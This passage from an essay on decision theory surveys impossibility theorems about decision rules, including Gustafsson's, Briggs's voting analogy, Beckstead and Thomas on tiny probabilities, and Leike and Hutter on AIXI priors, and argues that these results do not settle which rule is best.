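The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed his rule in 1951, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). Under this rule, the trader should buy bread if α is below one quarter, tea if it is between one quarter and one third, and umbrellas if it is higher. The rule doesn't select ice cream at any value of α, although ice cream is best in both hot and mild weather. An option can be the best in one scenario and still never be chosen by this rule, according to lecture slides from the University of Milan.

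In the same year the mathematician John Milnor compared such rules for Rand, where Arrow had worked on voting. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, tested them against a list of reasonable requirements. Each of the four breaks at least one, and no rule meets them all. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives a short proof of a similar result, with these requirements:

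- **Expansion consistency.** Adding an option does not change the agent's preference between two others.
- **Symmetry.** If there are only two options, they differ only in that two states have exchanged outcomes, and neither state is more probable than the other, then the options are equally good.
- **Invariance.** Splitting a state into two states with the same outcomes does not change any preference.
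- **Strong dominance.** If one option dominates another, the agent prefers it.
- **Transitivity.** This is the same as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom.

Suppose option A is worth 2 in dry weather and 1 in wet weather, and option B is worth 1 in dry weather and 2 in wet. By symmetry, they are equally good. Now split wet weather into drizzle and downpour, and add option C:

| | Dry | Drizzle | Downpour |
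|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

By invariance and expansion consistency, A and B are still equally good. B and C differ only in that their outcomes in dry weather and downpour are swapped, so they are equally good too. By transitivity, A and C are equally good. But C is better than A in drizzle and the same otherwise, so strong dominance requires the agent to prefer C. The five requirements therefore cannot all be met.

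Maximin and Hurwicz's rule break strong dominance, because A and C have the same best and worst outcomes. Minimax regret breaks it too, because A and C both have a largest regret of 1. Minimax regret also breaks expansion consistency. If the trader's supplier runs out of umbrellas, the largest regret stays at 5 for tea but falls from 7 to 4 for bread, so the trader buys bread instead of tea.

Equal weighting violates only invariance. If the trader distinguishes drizzle from downpour, the average for umbrellas rises to 5 and the average for ice cream falls to 3, though the utilities have not changed. The economist Ken Binmore considers this fatal, since the choice of states seems arbitrary. Maskin (1979) notes that there are many ways to describe nature. But Gustafsson's theorem implies that any rule that meets the other four requirements has the same problem. Gustafsson suggests counting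 two states as different only if some possible option has different outcomes in them, though he admits that this would probably create an enormous number of states.

Equal weighting is maximisation with particular probabilities, so one form of maximisation is among the rules that fall short. A maximiser who has a definite probability for wet weather escapes the contradiction, because splitting wet weather into two states also divides its probability between them. But the theorem is about people who have no such probabilities, and critics of maximisation deny that rationality requires everyone to have them.

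Maximisation can be derived from axioms, but so can other rules. According to *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), Milnor found axioms that characterise Hurwicz's rule. *Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* (2022) proves representation theorems for maximin, minimax regret and the competitive ratio, which computer scientists use to compare decisions made without knowing the future with the best decisions in hindsight. For example, suppose skis cost $10 a day to rent or $100 to buy, and you don't know how long you will keep skiing. If you rent for nine days and buy on the tenth, you never spend more than 1.9 times what you would have spent with perfect foresight. A representation theorem therefore favours maximisation only if the axioms behind maximisation are more convincing than those behind its rivals.

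Even dominance is harder to apply when outcomes have several parts. Consider two plans whose yearly rewards depend on one coin toss:

| | Heads, year 1 | Heads, year 2 | Tails, year 1 | Tails, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan B | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Buchak's Rhoda values an even chance of a gain at a quarter of that gain, so her choice between two plans can depend on whether she adds up the years or values each year's gamble first. Suppose a coin toss decides what each plan pays over two years. Plan A pays 10 in both years or nothing in either, and plan B pays 9 in one year or the other. If she adds up the years first, plan A is an even chance of 20, worth 5 to her, and plan B is a certain 9, so she prefers plan B. If she values each year's gamble first, plan A is worth 2.5 a year and plan B 2.25, so she prefers plan A. A maximiser who adds up yearly rewards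 values the plans at 10 and 9 in either order. Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, trace many current debates about choices with two components, such as risk and time, to a common "monotonicity problem". Maximisation has an advantage here if the order should not matter, but someone who dreads two bad years together has a reason to add up the years first.

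### Future selves as voters

Newcomb's problem divides maximisers because the choice is evidence about the world. Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, explains such disagreements by treating your possible future selves as voters. Each option has one voter, the future self who has chosen it and knows this. These selves want the same things but may have different beliefs, so they may rank the options differently. A decision rule has to combine their rankings, as a voting rule does.

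Briggs considers three theories that maximise different kinds of expected value, and argues that each gives bad advice in some cases. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a craving for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. Jeffrey's version of expected utility theory advises against smoking, because smoking would be evidence that you have the gene. Causal decision theory gives better advice here, but has trouble with an example of Andy Egan's. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and you are almost sure that only a psychopath would press it. If you now think you are probably not a psychopath, causal decision theory may recommend pressing it, even though you would expect to die once you had pressed it. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which compares each option's outcome in a given state of the world with a benchmark for that state, handles both cases well but fails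 in others.

Briggs sets out two conditions that an adequate decision rule should meet and proves that no rule meets both. An example based on Condorcet's cycle shows how a conflict of this kind can arise. Suppose you may take one of three closed boxes, and a very reliable predictor has filled them according to which one she expected you to take. The amounts are in millions of dollars:

| Predicted choice | Box A | Box B | Box C |
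|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If you take box A, you will be almost sure that she predicted it, so you will think that B would have been better and C worse. If you take B, you will think that C would have been better and A worse. If you take C, you will think that A would have been better and B worse.

It seems reasonable that a comparison of two boxes should depend only on the two selves who take them, and that the rule should follow those selves when they agree. The self who takes A and the self who takes B both think B is better than A. The selves who take B and C both think C is better than B, and the selves who take C and A both think A is better than C. A rule that meets both requirements must therefore rank the boxes in a circle.

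In Jeffrey's version, each box is worth $1 million if the predictor's mistakes are divided equally between the other two boxes. Causal decision theory gives the same values for someone who initially thinks the three predictions are equally probable. Both theories avoid the cycle, but they rank A and B equally even though the selves who take those boxes agree that B is better.

The conflict disappears if all the selves have the same beliefs. In the smoking example, you might notice the craving before you decide. You can already infer from the craving that you probably have the gene, so smoking provides no further evidence of it. The self who smokes and the self who doesn't then agree, and Jeffrey's version gives the same result as causal decision theory. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Briggs argues that most decisions are like this, and that all plausible decision rules give the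 same result for them. If so, most everyday choices cannot help us decide which rule is better.

In an online discussion of *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, the commenter Gwern wondered how far the analogy with voting holds, since information about the strength of preferences can resolve Arrow's paradox. Another commenter replied that Briggs's proof uses only rankings but still applies to theories that use utilities, so utilities alone don't remove the problem. In the boxes example, the selves all value money in the same way, so we can add up how much each expects to find in a given box. The total is $3 million for every box, so the boxes rank equally and there is no cycle. But this ranking ignores the agreement between the selves who take A and B. The extra information makes it easier to give up one of the requirements, but the requirements remain incompatible.

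### Tiny chances of enormous gains

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then to exchange that for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹. Each exchange looks like an improvement, but a person who accepts them all gives up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die.

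Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such prospects has at least one of three properties:

- **Recklessness.** For any certain payoff and any positive probability, however small, there is a finite payoff so large that having that chance of it is better.
- **Timidity.** However strictly we define a slight decrease in probability, there is some payoff and some slight decrease that no finite increase in the payoff can outweigh.
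- **Intransitivity.** The ranking breaks the transitivity axiom.

If a rule is not timid, the devil can always make the next exchange attractive by offering a large enough prize. A finite number of slight decreases can bring the probability of winning from 1 down to any positive number. If the rule is also transitive, it must rank the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless.

A maximiser is reckless if there is no limit to the utility of additional years, and timid if there is one. Buchak's rule has the same problem. If Rhoda follows it and values every year equally, each exchange multiplies the value of her ticket by about 0.999² × 10, or 9.98, so she accepts every exchange.

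The obvious remedy of ignoring any outcome whose probability is below some threshold fails when a prize is a random length of time between zero and one year. Every exact length has a probability of zero, so we would have to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair this rule by ignoring only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. The repaired rule is still timid, because it treats a chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives that is just below the threshold as no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above the threshold, of saving one life.

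Timid rules have other problems. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life is close to the limit of how good a life can be. A maximiser with such a limit may prefer an even chance of 10¹⁰ years to an even chance of 10⁸⁰, merely because losing the second gamble brings one extra second of misery. If the limit applies to the value of the whole world, the importance of helping people in poverty can depend on how many good lives there once were in distant galaxies.

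Beckstead and Thomas also give a general argument against timidity. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of being switched on, and will then save 1,000 lives. You can adjust it to save 10,000 instead, but with a 1 per cent risk of a fault that reduces the number to 999. The adjustment seems clearly worthwhile. Each further adjustment multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 adjustments, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with a probability of 9.9 per cent, and otherwise none. A timid rule can imply that this is no better than the original machine, although every adjustment seemed a large improvement.

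Reckless rules conflict with dominance principles. The St Petersburg game has infinite expected utility, but every possible prize is finite. Once you have played and know your prize, a reckless maximiser would advise you to exchange it for another chance to play, whatever the prize was. Yet before you played, a second ticket was no better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given transitivity, every reckless rule must break one of two principles. The first is that one option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. The second is that one option is better than another if it is better than each of the other's possible outcomes. With slight further assumptions, a reckless rule must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any certain finite payoff.

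The remaining possibility is to give up transitivity. Suppose three dice have the numbers 2, 4 and 9 on the first, 1, 6 and 8 on the second, and 3, 5 and 7 on the third, each number appearing on two faces. The first has a 5 in 9 chance of beating the second, the second has the same chance of beating the third, and the third has the same chance of beating the first. Anyone who prefers the die that will probably show the higher number therefore has cyclic preferences. *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (2020) compares such cases to Condorcet's cycle and concludes that choosing in this way can be justified. Someone who maximises the expected number is indifferent between the dice, because each averages 5.

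*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) replies to Beckstead and Thomas that people can set decision theory aside when it leads to paradox, as they did for most of history. This would limit a decision rule to ordinary stakes, much as single-peaked preferences limit the cases a voting rule must handle. But someone would still have to say where ordinary stakes end, and a sharp boundary could cause the same trouble as a probability threshold.

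The theorem covers rules nobody has proposed yet, so no future rule can be better than maximisation by avoiding all three properties. A future rule could still be better by having a milder form of one of them. Beckstead and Thomas found some of the costs of timidity, such as the extreme caution about an extra second of misery, in every timid theory they examined, but they did not prove that all timid theories have them. They say that avoiding these costs "would be an important formal achievement".

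### Environments that punish a rule

Other theorems concern agents that have to learn about their environment. Suppose a program chooses left or right at every turn. We can design an environment that runs a copy of the program on the same information and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does the opposite of the copy. The program never gets a reward, while another program that always does the opposite of the copy gets 1 every turn, for a discounted total of 10 if the discount factor is 0.9. So no computable policy does best in every computable environment.

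This is the idea behind Turing's reverser. Changing the program doesn't help, just as changing the tester didn't. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because the environment can calculate the program's probabilities and reward whichever action is less likely, so the program earns at most one half per turn on average.

A maximiser that knew which program the environment contained could do the opposite of what that program did. But an environment could contain a copy of the maximiser, with the same knowledge. Whatever the maximiser then did, another action would have been better, as with the predictor's three boxes.

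David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems compare average performance instead. Suppose each of three drawers either contains a coin or is empty, and you may open two of them. There are eight possible arrangements. If all eight count equally, every plan finds at least one coin in exactly six of them. This holds even if you choose the second drawer based on what you found in the first, because the first drawer's contents are no evidence about the others.

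The result depends heavily on counting every arrangement equally. If people usually put coins in adjacent drawers, some plans are better than others. For a maximiser, counting the arrangements equally means adopting a prior under which all the plans have the same expected utility. The theorems therefore don't show that other rules do at least as well as maximisation in our world, where the past is often a guide to the future.

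*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a similar prior for agents that care only about a fixed number of steps. The prior gives some probability to every computable environment, but it treats the agent's actions as if its controls had been secretly relabelled at random. The agent then has no reason to prefer one action to another, so every policy maximises its expected reward.

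Leike and Hutter mainly study AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward with a prior over all computable environments. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that no policy dominates the policy of such an agent, and considered this necessary for optimality. Leike and Hutter later showed that, when all computable environments are possible, every policy meets this condition.

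Suppose policy Y dominates policy X. Then the two must act differently in some situation that both can reach. We can design an environment that reproduces the events leading up to that situation, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent acts as X does and 0 for ever if it does not. X does better than Y in this environment, so Y does not dominate X. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because they favour X over rival policies. The environments are simple, so the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves it for a class defined in a different way.

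Across all computable environments, no policy dominates AIXI, but no policy dominates one that never does anything either, because some of those environments reward doing nothing. On Carlsmith's farm, planting either crop dominated doing nothing, because there were only two kinds of farm and neither rewarded idleness.

Leike and Hutter also show how much AIXI depends on its prior. For any computable policy, they construct a prior under which departing from that policy probably means earning nothing forever. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than a negligible reward from doing so. As with the slot machine that the maximiser never tried, experience does not correct the mistake. For example, if AIXI earns 1 for each digit it predicts correctly in a sequence of 0s and 1s, such a prior can make it follow a policy that gets only a third of the digits right, although guessing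 at random would get half.

A policy is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the average gap between its value and the best value available from the agent's current situation shrinks to zero over time. AIXI does not meet this demanding standard. Tor Lattimore devised a policy, BayesExp, which adds extra exploration to maximisation and does meet it, so by this standard a better policy than AIXI's already exists.

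Leike and Hutter doubt that it is a good standard. An agent can meet the standard by walking into a trap where rewards are low whatever it does, because the best value available is then low too. BayesExp also has to explore in ways that it expects to be very dangerous or to lose a lot of reward. They leave open what a good standard would be.

### Why the theorems do not rank the rules

Counting the requirements each rule breaks does not settle which rule is best. On Gustafsson's list, minimax regret breaks two, but equal weighting, maximin and Hurwicz's rule each break one. The count also depends on how we write the list. If we replaced strong dominance with one requirement for choices with two states and another for choices with more, maximin would break two. We could avoid this by deciding how much each requirement matters, but that would depend on considered judgements, which differ from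 person to person.

One participant in the online discussion of Briggs's theorem objected that it gives no way to distinguish causal decision theory from an "evil" version that always picks the worst option. The reply was that Briggs only set out to show that no theory is entirely adequate. Causal decision theory is obviously better than the evil version, but showing this takes another argument.

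If critics reject a new rule because it is timid, that is poor evidence that the rule is worse than maximisation, because maximisation with a bounded utility function is timid too. The theorems show that no rule can avoid all three of recklessness, timidity and intransitivity, so the failure to find one that does is not evidence that no better rule exists.

To prove that no rule is better than maximisation, someone would first have to establish how serious each kind of failure is. They would then have to show that every other rule has failures at least as serious as maximisation's.
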